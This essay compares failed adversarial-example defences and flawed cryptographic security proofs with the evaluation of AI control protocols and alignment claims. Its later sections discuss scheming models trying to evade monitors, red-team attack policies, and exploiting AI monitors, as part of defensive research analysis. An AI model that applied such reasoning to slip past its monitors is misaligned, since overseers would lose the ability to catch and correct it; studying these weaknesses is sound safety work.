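A defence called Sabre was still published at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) lists results in the Sabre paper that no correct evaluation could produce. The Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who can change every colour value by up to half its range. That is enough to turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. The paper also reported that, in some tests, the model was more accurate under attack than without one. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and directed it to the relevant passages.

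Sabre's designers replied that they took "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks, and that designing an attack against their own defence was outside the paper's scope. They accepted that successful changes must exist at the larger limit but said an attack might not find them. This reply treats an attack's failure to find those changes as if it were security. After Carlini broke the original code, they revised it three times, and he broke each revision by changing about one line.

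Carlini's talk in Vienna included a recorded demonstration that closely matches the last of these breaks, though Carlini did not name the defence. Without an attack, the classifier was right on 92% of pictures. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested. Carlini reasoned that if moving in one direction made the model better, moving in the opposite direction should make it worse. Adding a single minus sign to the test reduced accuracy to about 5%.

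### How far the best defences have come

A field's worst papers are a poor measure of its progress, so Carlini also showed the best results on CIFAR-10 over time. In 2020 they seemed to be rising steadily towards about 90% by the time of the talk. RobustBench gives these figures:

| Classifier | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
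| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry overall, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training, the method behind most of the leading entries, adds attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training data. Athalye and colleagues measured about 47% accuracy under attack for the 2018 method, and later attacks have lowered this only to 44%. Scores based on attacks can be fairly stable if the defence doesn't work by disrupting the attacker's search.

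Carlini called the period after 2020 a plateau. The best score rose by almost eight percentage points, only a third of the gain expected from the earlier trend. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models all date from 2018 to 2024. The lack of newer ones may partly reflect researchers' move to language models. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the best model on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of images correctly without an attack and only 42.66% under attack.

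Making a model resistant to attack also makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, much as a control protocol can make a model less useful. Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models with undefended models of the same or similar design. The defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, can still rank the wrong model first. MeanSparse scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack lowered its score to 73.10% and it is now second. Bunzel's paper, published in July 2026, still describes MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on the higher score.

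Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they asked whether larger models and more data would close the gap. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. Even getting close to that limit would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available in 2024.

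They then showed the attacked pictures to people in a small study, and estimated that people would also label only about 90% of them correctly. Some of the permitted changes had altered a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. A picture labelled "horse" might no longer look like a horse, but the rules still counted any other answer as a win for the attacker. This was one of the most precisely defined games in machine learning, and researchers had used its win condition for years, although it was wrong for roughly one attacked picture in ten.

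### Defences that come with a proof

Some researchers avoid the uncertainty of testing by attack by proving that no permitted change can alter a classifier's answer. The main technique for large models is randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier f into another classifier, g. To label a picture, g makes many copies, adds random noise to each from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer.

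Suppose f answers "cat" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half. Then g also answers "cat" for every picture within a distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

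The proof starts from the fact that moving the picture by a distance r moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Much of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the share of "cat" answers can fall only gradually. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the share falls fastest if a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates the "cat" copies from the rest. In that case it falls from p = Φ(z) to Φ(z − r/σ), which is above one half whenever r is less than σz. Since z = Φ⁻¹(p), "cat" remains the most common answer up to the distance R. Like the proof for ElGamal encryption, this proof covers every attacker in the class, however the attacker searches.

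g can only estimate p from a sample. Suppose σ = 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies come out as "cat". By the same calculation as for clean runs in a control evaluation, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is 1.37. If 10,000 copies all agree, R rises only to 1.72. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of 1.74, so even with 10,000 unanimous copies, R would be slightly too small to cover the standard game. More noise would increase R but also make the pictures harder to recognise.

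In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI gives results for DensePure, a method of this kind. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DensePure could guarantee the right answer for 77.8% of pictures when changes stayed within a small distance, and for 54.6% at three times that distance, which is still too small a change for people to see. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also criticises randomised smoothing in general because its guarantees typically cover only changes too small for people to notice and because it needs a lot of computing power.

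A guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside its limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack that broke certified defences. If a certificate is valid, an attacker can succeed only by making a change it doesn't cover.

One small classifier on RobustBench was trained so that a computer could verify its answers. Its designers proved that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, and the best attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure is known to within half a percentage point. But the classifier gets only 44.73% right even without an attack. The leading model is far more accurate both with and without attacks but has no comparable proof, so users have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a proof.

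### Why language models are harder to test

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks also defeated defences meant to stop people from misusing or hijacking language models.

Carlini had feared that papers on language models would claim security without defining it, and that people would then have to test the claims by hand. In the image game, the attacker wins if the label is wrong, but no one has a comparable mathematical function for deciding whether a model has given instructions for building a bomb. An automatic attack also needs a score that improves gradually as it gets closer to success. Text consists of separate words and word fragments, so an attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts the way they can adjust a pixel's colour.

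After the talk, an audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend, since there are far fewer possible short texts than pictures. Carlini agreed it might be, but did not expect to be able to tell whether anyone had succeeded. Carlini could check a new image defence in two days, but didn't think anybody knew how to do the same for a language model.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the set of permitted attacks on a language model has no natural limit. Attacks on pictures can be limited to small changes, which usually preserve a picture's meaning, but a request to a language model can take any form. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which can make the test circular. A defence that blocked every answer the same judge rejects would get a perfect score,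 even on cases the judge gets wrong.

Rando and colleagues also thought it significant that people still outperformed automated methods at finding the worst attacks. That had begun to change by 2026 with models such as GPT-Red. Better automated attackers make testing cheaper, but they don't determine what counts as a win or show that the search was exhaustive.

Some researchers are more hopeful because newer models are harder to attack and because never giving certain information is a simpler task than labelling every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can get better at resisting typical attacks while remaining weak against the best ones. A user can also split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

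Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose a problem that does not contain the whole problem of adversarial examples, because otherwise they would lose. Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, formal problems, arguing that a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones. They still see value in attacks on loosely defined targets if the danger is real and immediate.

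### What carries over to control evaluations

A control evaluation has a clearer win condition than most tests of harmful text. Evaluators can check whether a model copied a dummy secret without judging how harmful its answer was. They also usually have a separate team attack the protocol, whereas the designers of image defences mostly tested their own work. Both differences should reduce the errors that Tramèr and colleagues found. But a separate team can still stop too early, and judging by the history of image defences, a new protocol's first score will probably be too high.

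The checks on attacks transfer easily to control evaluations. Evaluators can run the red team's attack with the safeguards switched off to check that it works at all. Giving a red team more information or more permissions should not lower its success rate. If a scheming model can recognise which attack suits its task, the rule about combining attacks also applies, and evaluators should take the worst result for each type of task, not just for each attack policy.

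The image attacker is in some respects much more powerful than a scheming model would be. It has a complete copy of the classifier and can try millions of changes at no risk, which Carlini suggested may have made the problem too hard. A scheming model may have only a description of its monitor, and the developer may shut it down after its first failed attempt. FAR.AI similarly notes that a model can't practise against a one-off final check by trial and error. So the failure to solve the image game doesn't imply that control must fail.

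The ease of attack also helped researchers correct their mistakes. An outsider could download an image defence, run the gradient calculation and publish a lower score within days. Nobody can compute a gradient through a human reviewer or a company's procedures, and outsiders can't download a protocol that the company keeps private. An inflated score for a control protocol could therefore go uncorrected for much longer than one for an image defence.

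Whether AI control faces the problem of adversarial examples depends on the protocol. Many protocols use an AI model as a monitor, and FAR.AI expects such monitors to be exploitable even if they are very capable. Its researchers trained a program that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. If a protocol is safe only as long as its monitor never misjudges any output the model could write, the blue team faces a harder version of the adversarial image problem, with no limit on how much the attacker can change. The blue team can avoid this by withholding permissions, so that the most damaging actions are impossible even if the monitor makes a mistake.

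## How well has refereeing worked in cryptography?

Designers of image defences usually discovered their mistakes when somebody attacked the defence. Cryptographers hope to find theirs earlier, because a referee can check a security proof before anyone relies on the scheme. Anyone who recommends this practice to alignment researchers should know its record, which includes errors that referees missed for ten years.

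Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, began publishing critiques of security proofs in 2004. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) collects fifteen years of examples. They accept that proofs make designers more precise and rule out some kinds of attack. Like Damgård, they think the word "proof" is too strong. They prefer "argument", which is less likely to discourage outsiders from asking questions. The examples are one-sided, because Koblitz and Menezes looked for failures and say little about the proofs that have held up.

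### Where a security argument can fail

Koblitz and Menezes divide a security argument into four parts: the protocol description, the definitions, the assumptions and the proof. Ideally, somebody also explains to users what the theorem guarantees.

A protocol description can fail by leaving out a check. One team proposed a faster way to verify many digital signatures together. The method worked only if part of each signature belonged to a particular group of numbers, but it did not check this, and Boyd and Pavlovski used the omission to break it. The team had not published a security proof in their paper. They said only that earlier techniques would supply one, with "details omitted due to page limits".

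Definitions can go out of date. In the standard definition of a secure signature, which dates from 1984, the adversary wins by forging the owner's signature on a new message. At the time, nobody had a reason to claim another person's signature as their own. But suppose players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers, and the winner collects the prize by producing the public key that verifies the signature. With some schemes that meet the 1984 definition, a cheat can construct a new key that verifies the winner's signature and collect the prize first. In 2015 somebody found an attack of this kind on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, the most popular issuer of the certificates that identify websites. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website, but Let's Encrypt fixed the protocol before using it.

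The assumptions behind a proof can be false. The designers of one encryption scheme assumed that a new family of equations was hard to solve, and proposed two sets of parameters that should each have taken about 2^80 steps to break. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the secret keys in 5 minutes for one set and 30 minutes for the other. Koblitz and Menezes point out that few people have a reason to test an assumption invented for a single scheme. Refuting it may not break the scheme, and the designers can quickly write a new proof from a slightly different assumption.

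Readers can misapply a correct theorem. An asymptotic theorem shows that the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, a source of pseudorandom bits, can safely produce about log log n bits per step, where n is a large number it uses. Some readers took this to mean 9 bits per step when n is 768 bits long. Koblitz and Menezes put these values into the best concrete bounds available, and one bound guaranteed security only against adversaries whose running time was less than a huge negative number.

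### The missing step in OAEP

Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP in 1994 as a way to encrypt messages with any trapdoor permutation, a trapdoor function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. OAEP with RSA as the permutation became the industry standard for RSA encryption in the version of PKCS#1 that followed the one Bleichenbacher broke.

To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random string r and computes

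s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by zeros)

t = H(s) ⊕ r

y = f(s followed by t)

The ciphertext is y. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so applying it twice with the same string changes nothing. G and H are public hash functions, which scramble their input, and f is the permutation. The receiver undoes f with the secret key, recovers r as H(s) ⊕ t, and computes G(r) ⊕ s. If the result doesn't end in the right number of zeros, the receiver rejects the ciphertext.

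Cryptographers widely believed that OAEP could withstand an adversary who sees a target ciphertext and can then have any other ciphertext decrypted. In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup wrote that he could find no complete proof of this. The 1994 paper proved that OAEP had a property called plaintext awareness, which roughly means that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside. It asserted without proof that this property was enough to withstand such an adversary. A 1998 paper defined plaintext awareness differently and proved that the new version was enough, but nobody had shown that OAEP had the new version.

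The difficulty is that the reduction must answer the adversary's decryption requests without the secret key. The proof treats G and H as random oracles, idealised functions that return a random output for each new input, and the reduction records every input the adversary queries. An adversary who makes a valid ciphertext from scratch has almost certainly queried the r and s inside it, so the reduction can find the message from its record. But the challenger also used G, at some string r\*, when it made the target ciphertext, and an adversary might reuse r\* without ever querying it.

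Shoup shows how. Write s\*, t\* and x\* for the values inside the target, and let the adversary choose any non-zero string Δ of the same length as the message. It then sets

s = s\* ⊕ (Δ followed by zeros)

t = t\* ⊕ H(s\*) ⊕ H(s)

and applies f to the pair. The receiver computes H(s) ⊕ t, which equals H(s\*) ⊕ t\* and is therefore r\*. It then computes G(r\*) ⊕ s, which is x\* ⊕ Δ followed by the right number of zeros. The receiver accepts the ciphertext and returns x\* ⊕ Δ, and the adversary combines this with Δ to get x\*.

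This isn't a practical attack on OAEP, because f hides s\* and t\* from the adversary. But Shoup also constructed an artificial setting in which secure trapdoor permutations exist and OAEP is insecure with some of them. A standard reduction, which uses the permutation and the adversary as black boxes, would also work in that setting. So no such reduction exists, and writing the old proof out more carefully could not fill the gap.

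Shoup repaired the design with OAEP+, a variant that is essentially as efficient and has a complete proof. Shoup also found that RSA-OAEP itself is secure with exponent 3, and other cryptographers soon extended this to all exponents. These proofs still use random oracles and depend on special algebraic properties of RSA, so the industry standard was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". The extended proof is also very loose, with a reduction less efficient than the general one for OAEP+, which Shoup already considered too inefficient to give a meaningful guarantee for 1024-bit RSA keys.

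According to Koblitz and Menezes, nobody noticed the gap in the original proof for seven years. Four cryptographers, including Pointcheval, later wrote that people had overlooked how long a proof must be discussed publicly before anyone can trust it.

### How an attempted repair broke OCB2

Rogaway, who had broken the NSA's dual counter mode in less than a day, published a fast authenticated encryption method called OCB2 in 2004, with a security proof. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009.

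In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu were rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes and looking for possible improvements. They noticed what looked like a tiny gap and first tried to fix it, because they strongly believed that OCB2 was secure. After several failed attempts, they found that they could forge messages. They confirmed the attack on the reference software and announced it in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018).

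The crack lay between two parts of the proof. OCB2 uses a component that combines a block M with a secret mask L and a block cipher E, such as AES, in one of two ways:

L ⊕ E(L ⊕ M) for ordinary blocks

E(L ⊕ M) for some steps near the end of a message

The component has its own security proof, which assumes that nobody applies both formulas to the same M and L. The two results would differ by L, so anyone who obtained both could work out the mask. Rogaway had stated this condition in 2004, but Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, a longer paper with the same title, that OCB2 does not always meet it. An attacker can make the sender use one formula during encryption and the receiver use the other on a doctored ciphertext. The simplest forgery always works and needs only one encryption, one decryption and almost no computing.

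Inoue and Minematsu reported that their attacks did not affect the privacy of OCB2. Within about three weeks, Bertram Poettering showed that its privacy could fail too, and Tetsu Iwata announced a way to recover whole messages. The attacks also contradicted a separate analysis of OCB by Aoki and Yasuda, who agreed they would have to reconsider their claims about OCB2. ISO began removing OCB2 from its standard. A provably secure repair needs one extra ⊕ operation per message, but it doesn't work with existing OCB2 software. Two other versions, OCB1 and OCB3, are unaffected.

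Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer who has exposed errors in other security proofs, called the story "terrifying". The proof had contributed to the false confidence in OCB2, but it also helped Inoue and Minematsu find the flaw. Cryptographers had studied OCB2 for 14 years without finding a practical attack, and Inoue and Minematsu found one by investigating a step in the proof that did not work.

### Bluetooth and the wrong protocol

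When two devices with screens, such as a phone and a laptop, connect by Bluetooth, they can agree on a secret key as follows. Each device picks a secret number, uses it to compute a point (x, y) on an elliptic curve, and sends the point to the other. Each device then combines its own secret number with the other's point, and both arrive at the same key. An intruder between the devices could substitute different points, so both screens show a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. The devices compute this number from the x-coordinates of the two points and some random values.

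In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he described as a rigorous proof that this procedure is secure. He treated the curve as an abstract group, in which points have no separate coordinates, so in the version he analysed the devices compute the six digits from the whole points.

Nine years later Biham and Neumann noticed that an intruder could therefore change the y-coordinates and the numbers on the two screens would still match. If the intruder set both y-coordinates to zero, the two devices would compute a key of zero whenever both of their secret numbers were even, which happens a quarter of the time. Koblitz and Menezes calculate that in Lindell's version the numbers on the screens would have differed with probability 0.999999. The attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations, when manufacturers were shipping about one Bluetooth product a year for every two people in the world.

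The first game in a proof has to describe the actual scheme, but the first game in Lindell's proof described a slightly different one. A referee could have checked every line of the reduction without finding this mistake.

### Ten flawed proofs

Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security claims with fallacies in their proofs. All ten concern methods that are or have been important in practice, and seven of the proofs appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences.

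| What the proof concerned | Proof published | Paper explaining the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OAEP encryption | 1994 | 2002 |
| Signature schemes | 2002 | 2012 |
| Encryption with a person's identity as the public key | 2003 | 2005 |
| GCM, a form of authenticated encryption | 2004 | 2012 |
| HMQV, a way to agree on a key | 2005 | 2007 |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC, for authenticating messages | 2005 and 2006 | 2016 |
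| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 |
| XLS, a symmetric encryption method | 2007 | 2014 |
| Tweakable encryption | 2007 | 2015 |
| The equivalence of two idealised models | 2008 | 2011 |

Shoup's work on OAEP circulated before the 2002 journal version. Even allowing for that, six of the ten flaws took about seven years or more to become known.

A scheme with a flawed proof may still be secure. The researchers who found the error in the GCM proof also repaired the proof, and the current version of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, uses GCM. Koblitz and Menezes nominate Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute as the field's most prolific finder of flaws. Some of the proofs in which he found errors needed only a correction, and the one for CBC-MAC holds with a weaker bound. But XLS turned out to be completely insecure, and its designers withdrew it.

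HMQV shows how a faulty proof can make a design worse. Hugo Krawczyk based it on an older protocol but dropped a check on public keys, because his proof seemed not to need it and the protocol would run faster without it. The older protocol included the check to prevent a known attack. Krawczyk's proof was flawed, and the same attack worked on some versions of HMQV.

We can't use the list to estimate how often security proofs are wrong. It contains only errors that somebody looked for and found, and it doesn't include a count of the proofs that other people have rechecked and found sound. The list is incomplete even for well-known schemes, since OCB2 and Bluetooth are not among the ten.

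### Why referees miss errors

Koblitz and Menezes mainly blame the working conditions of academic cryptographers. Most papers appear in conference proceedings with strict deadlines, so both authors and reviewers rush. Authors usually put their security proofs in an appendix, which reviewers are not expected to read. Journal editors struggle to find anyone willing to write a detailed report. Careful reviewing brings little recognition, and reviewers are under pressure to publish their own work.

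The number of papers has also grown. In 2002 cryptographers posted fewer than four papers a week on the field's main preprint server. By 2018 they were posting 24 a week, or 1,251 in the year. Part of the increase came from a larger field, but Koblitz and Menezes see no comparable growth in high-quality research.

Leading cryptographers who work on security proofs had made similar complaints. Shai Halevi listed the preference for conferences over journals as one of the social reasons for unreliable proofs. Bellare and Rogaway thought many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable" and warned that the field might be approaching "a crisis of rigor". Their warning appeared in the 2006 paper on triple encryption, whose own proof was found to be flawed three years later.

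### The case for rigour

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), a reply to an article by Koblitz and Menezes, Goldreich argues that errors are a reason to apply rigorous analysis more carefully, not to abandon it. A designer's intuition is less reliable in cryptography than in fields that study normal behaviour, because attackers move second and usually do something unexpected. Goldreich says schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and proofs, but gives no figures.

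Goldreich also thinks the critics misjudge what changed in the 1980s. People had written proofs before then, but often about the wrong property. For example, some texts called an encryption scheme secure if nobody could work out the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets that definition.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Goldreich considers "provable security" an odd and inappropriate term, and Koblitz and Menezes want to drop it. On random oracles, each side takes the position one might expect from the other. Koblitz and Menezes find the assumption fairly harmless, because the only schemes known to fail because of it are contrived. Goldreich would abolish it as a basis for security claims, because too many people mistake a sanity check in an idealised model for evidence about real systems.

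The history of OAEP and OCB2 supports Goldreich on the value of written proofs. In both cases somebody found the error by reading the proof closely, and the failed step showed what needed repair. But this happened years after each scheme was published, and the claim of a proof may have discouraged others from looking, an effect that Koblitz and Menezes worry about.

### A correct theorem and a disputed guarantee

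HMAC is a popular way to attach a short tag to a message so that a receiver who shares a secret key with the sender can verify where the message came from. In 2006 Bellare published a new security proof for NMAC, a close relative of HMAC. The theorem is that if no feasible adversary can distinguish NMAC's compression function f, with a hidden key, from a random function, then none can distinguish NMAC from a random function either.

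To work out what this meant in practice, Bellare needed to know how well f resists attack. He assumed that the best general attack was to guess the key. Under that assumption, the theorem guaranteed security up to roughly 2^60 requests when using the hash function SHA1 and messages of up to about a million blocks.

In 2012, Koblitz and Menezes objected to Bellare's reduction because it uses the pair of messages that maximizes a certain probability. Such a pair must exist, but nobody has a practical way to find it. The assumption about f therefore has to cover attackers who have information that exists but that nobody can find. Such an attacker might know, for example, the input for which the fifth bit of f's output is most often 1, which would help far more than guessing keys. By their calculation, the theorem guarantees security only up to about 2^30 requests, a billion instead of a billion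 billion.

Bellare replied by email that concrete security had always allowed such attackers, and was surprised that anyone unfamiliar with this would read the paper. Many theorists regard allowing them as a strength, because a theorem that covers more attackers seems to prove more. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the theorem also assumes more, since f must resist attacks that nobody could carry out. No experiment can test whether it does.

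Their calculation did not break HMAC or refute the implication Bellare proved. Both sides were reading the same theorem but disagreed about which class of adversaries to consider, and that choice changed the practical guarantee by a factor of a billion. In 2014 Gaži, Pietrzak and Rybár published a simpler proof that does not need the unfindable messages.

### Who chooses the definitions?

Goldreich treats cryptography as a science that discovers facts. Rogaway thinks that cryptographers construct much of it, and that their tastes determine which definitions they write. His main example is one of his own definitions.

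In 1997 Rogaway, Bellare and two colleagues defined secure encryption for people who share a secret key. They took for granted that encryption had to use fresh random bits and that its only purpose was to keep messages private. If somebody had shown Rogaway an encryption scheme that also detected forgeries, he might have advised them not to call it encryption.

The definition didn't suit the people who used encryption. They often assumed that encryption would detect forgeries, as the designers of Kerberos, a login system from MIT, had done. They also needed to authenticate things they couldn't encrypt, such as the address on a packet of data, and they often failed to generate good random bits. Between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and others developed the definition of authenticated encryption to meet these needs. Its later form also requires protecting unencrypted data such as addresses from tampering,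 and allows any value used only once, such as a counter, in place of the random bits. TLS 1.3 permits only encryption of this kind.

A referee who shares the author's training may miss such a problem, because neither of them sees the questionable choice as a choice. Rogaway notes that security proofs dominate more in the United States than in Europe, while academics in Europe, Israel and Japan have done more work on breaking shared-key ciphers. Referees from several traditions would probably notice more problems than referees from one.

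### From games to programs

Bellare and Rogaway's 2006 paper also proposed a remedy for the crisis it described. If authors write each game as a short program, a game hop becomes an edit to the code, and a reader can check whether the edit changes anything the adversary sees. Computers can check such edits too, and Halevi had already called for a tool to do so.

CryptoVerif, a tool by Bruno Blanchet, automatically searches for the chain of games, sometimes with hints from the user. In 2006 Blanchet and Pointcheval used it to produce a proof for a simple signature scheme. Koblitz compared the result with Bellare and Rogaway's original proof and was unimpressed. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the program had formalised an intuitive argument without producing a real reduction.

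CertiCrypt, by Gilles Barthe and colleagues, followed a few years later. It runs inside Coq, a general-purpose proof assistant, which checks every step down to the rules of logic. In 2011 the team used it to check a proof of OAEP and corrected minor errors in the published versions. Its successor, EasyCrypt, saves work by passing routine steps to automatic solvers, but users then have to trust the solvers.

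Machine checking can miss attacks. Researchers had used CryptoVerif, another automated method and handwritten proofs to study the TLS 1.3 option for parties who already share a key. In March 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack on this option that misleads a client about whom it is talking to by reflecting its messages back. They traced the oversight to gaps in the other automated analysis and in the handwritten proofs, and warned that automatic tools can give wrong or incomplete results if their model leaves something out.

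### What AI adds, and what a checker settles

In 2019 Koblitz and Menezes still doubted that computer-checked proofs would save human effort. AI models now do much of the labour, as Claude did in Stebila's work. In July 2025 the AI company Harmonic announced that its system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs checked in Lean, a proof assistant with a large library of checked mathematics. A small program at Lean's core verifies every finished proof.

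By November 2026 AI could do the same for a famous open problem. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, for most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about the data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model that is not public, found a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

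The certificate establishes that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, so nobody has to trust the company or the model, or rely on a referee to catch every gap in the proof. As with Stebila's theorems, people still have to confirm that the statement in the file is the intended one. This is manageable because the conjecture is a precise statement about mathematical objects, and specialists had agreed on its wording long before anyone could prove it.

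A security theorem also has to match something outside mathematics. Lean would have rejected the original argument for OAEP, because one implication had no proof. It would also have rejected the one for OCB2, because the author would have had to prove that the scheme always met the condition on its component. But Lean would have accepted Bellare's theorem about NMAC, and that would not have settled how many requests a user could safely allow. It could also have accepted a proof about the version of Bluetooth that Lindell wrote down. To find the mistake in that version, somebody had to check in the Bluetooth specification which coordinates went into the six digits.

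## Which alignment claims can be stated as games?

Alignment researchers have no agreed statement to compare a proof with, unlike the specialists who read the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. In *Cryptography and AI*, a 2025 talk to cryptographers, Vaikuntanathan listed a series of successful attacks on the filters around AI models, then added that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment". Before 1982, cryptographers could likewise break ciphers but had no definition of a break.

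Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, thinks cryptographers can help because they routinely ask what access an adversary has, what she wants and how to measure her success. He also warned that they may need to think differently. Cryptographers start from theory and assume the worst, while machine-learning researchers tend to be empirical and optimistic.

In a control evaluation, the evaluators can answer all three of these questions without defining alignment, because they define only an unacceptable outcome and don't have to say what a well-meaning model would do instead. But the score measures only the safeguards. The red team's attack policy replaces the model's own choices, so an honest model and a scheming model with the same abilities would get the same score.

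Some researchers have tried to define more ambitious properties as games, including the quality of answers, the absence of hidden triggers, and the truth of claims that people can't check for themselves.

### Good answers

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines an abstract AI system called an AIOracle. It has a learning phase, which turns data into a model, and an inference phase, in which the model takes a prompt and some context and returns a result. A predicate φ returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. If an assistant answers "What is my next meeting?" with "The one after your current meeting", φ returns 0 because the answer is correct but useless.

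Their completeness game tests the system when nobody is interfering with it:

1. The challenger trains the model on data from a large source.
2. An efficient algorithm B, which can read the source but not the model, picks a prompt and a context.
3. The model returns a result.
4. The game outputs φ(prompt, context, result).

The system is p-complete if the game outputs 1 with probability at least p for every efficient B.

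In the security game, an adversary picks the prompt and wins if the result fails φ. The definition lists the adversary's powers, which may include seeing the model, changing the context or tampering with the training data. It also excludes trivial wins. An adversary who trains the model to believe that elephants can fly gets no credit when the model says so. The adversary's advantage is

Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p)

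If a system is 0.98-complete and an adversary can get a bad result 30% of the time, the advantage is 0.28.

The adversary in this game is an outsider, not the model. A scheming model would count as a defective system, because p would be low if B could find prompts that made the model misbehave.

Villa and colleagues state that φ is not implementable, meaning that nobody can write a program to compute it. In the signature game, by contrast, a program can check whether a forgery is valid. φ also depends on who chooses the model's objectives. If a developer wants a model to say that elephants can fly, then a model that says so meets its objectives. The framework therefore doesn't define alignment, but it allows proofs that hold for any φ.

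### Secrecy against learning

One of these proofs is about the confidentiality of training data. In a standard privacy game, the adversary chooses all but one of n training examples and proposes two candidates for the last one. The challenger picks one by coin toss, trains the model and shows it to the adversary, who guesses which candidate was used. Suppose no adversary can guess correctly with probability above 1/2 + ε.

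Suppose the system is learning to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Villa and colleagues swap the labels of the training pictures one at a time, until after n swaps every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "cat". Each swap changes only one example, so the privacy guarantee limits the resulting change in the probability of any particular behaviour to at most 2ε. All n swaps together can therefore change that probability by at most 2nε.

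With the original labels, the model gives a new picture the right label with probability p. With all the labels swapped, it should learn the swapped names equally well, so it gives the originally right label with probability only 1 − p. The difference between these is at most 2nε, so

p ≤ 1/2 + nε

This is a chain of game hops like those in Shoup's tutorial. With 10,000 pictures and ε equal to one in a million, the classifier is right at most 51% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

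The result leaves more room for accurate learning than Villa and colleagues' description of a fundamental conflict suggests. The bound no longer restricts accuracy once ε reaches 1/(2n). For 10,000 pictures, that means an adversary who guesses right 50.005% of the time. So the proof rules out accurate learning only under the near-perfect secrecy that cryptographers usually demand, and only if every training example is secret. Villa and colleagues agree that protecting every example is excessive. A developer could remove confidential data before training, handle it separately, or make φ reject any result that reveals it. But each option requires identifying the confidential data, which is another classification problem.

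### Splitting helpfulness from harmlessness

φ can combine several requirements, such as φ1 for harmlessness and φ2 for helpfulness. Villa and colleagues propose building a system from two parts: a "creative" one that suggests a result meeting φ2, and a "boring" one that accepts or rejects it according to φ1. If the boring part rejects the suggestion, the user gets an empty result.

Their theorem is that if both parts are complete and secure, so is the combination. If the parts are p1-complete and p2-complete, the combination is p-complete for some

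p ≥ p1 + p2 − 1

If one part of a system works 99% of the time and another works 98% of the time, the whole should work at least 97% of the time, because it can fail only if one of the parts does. The security bound has the same form. An adversary's chance of getting a bad result from the whole is at most the sum of its chances against the two parts. This would let developers test a model and its filter separately and add up the risks, as cryptographers do with the hops in a proof.

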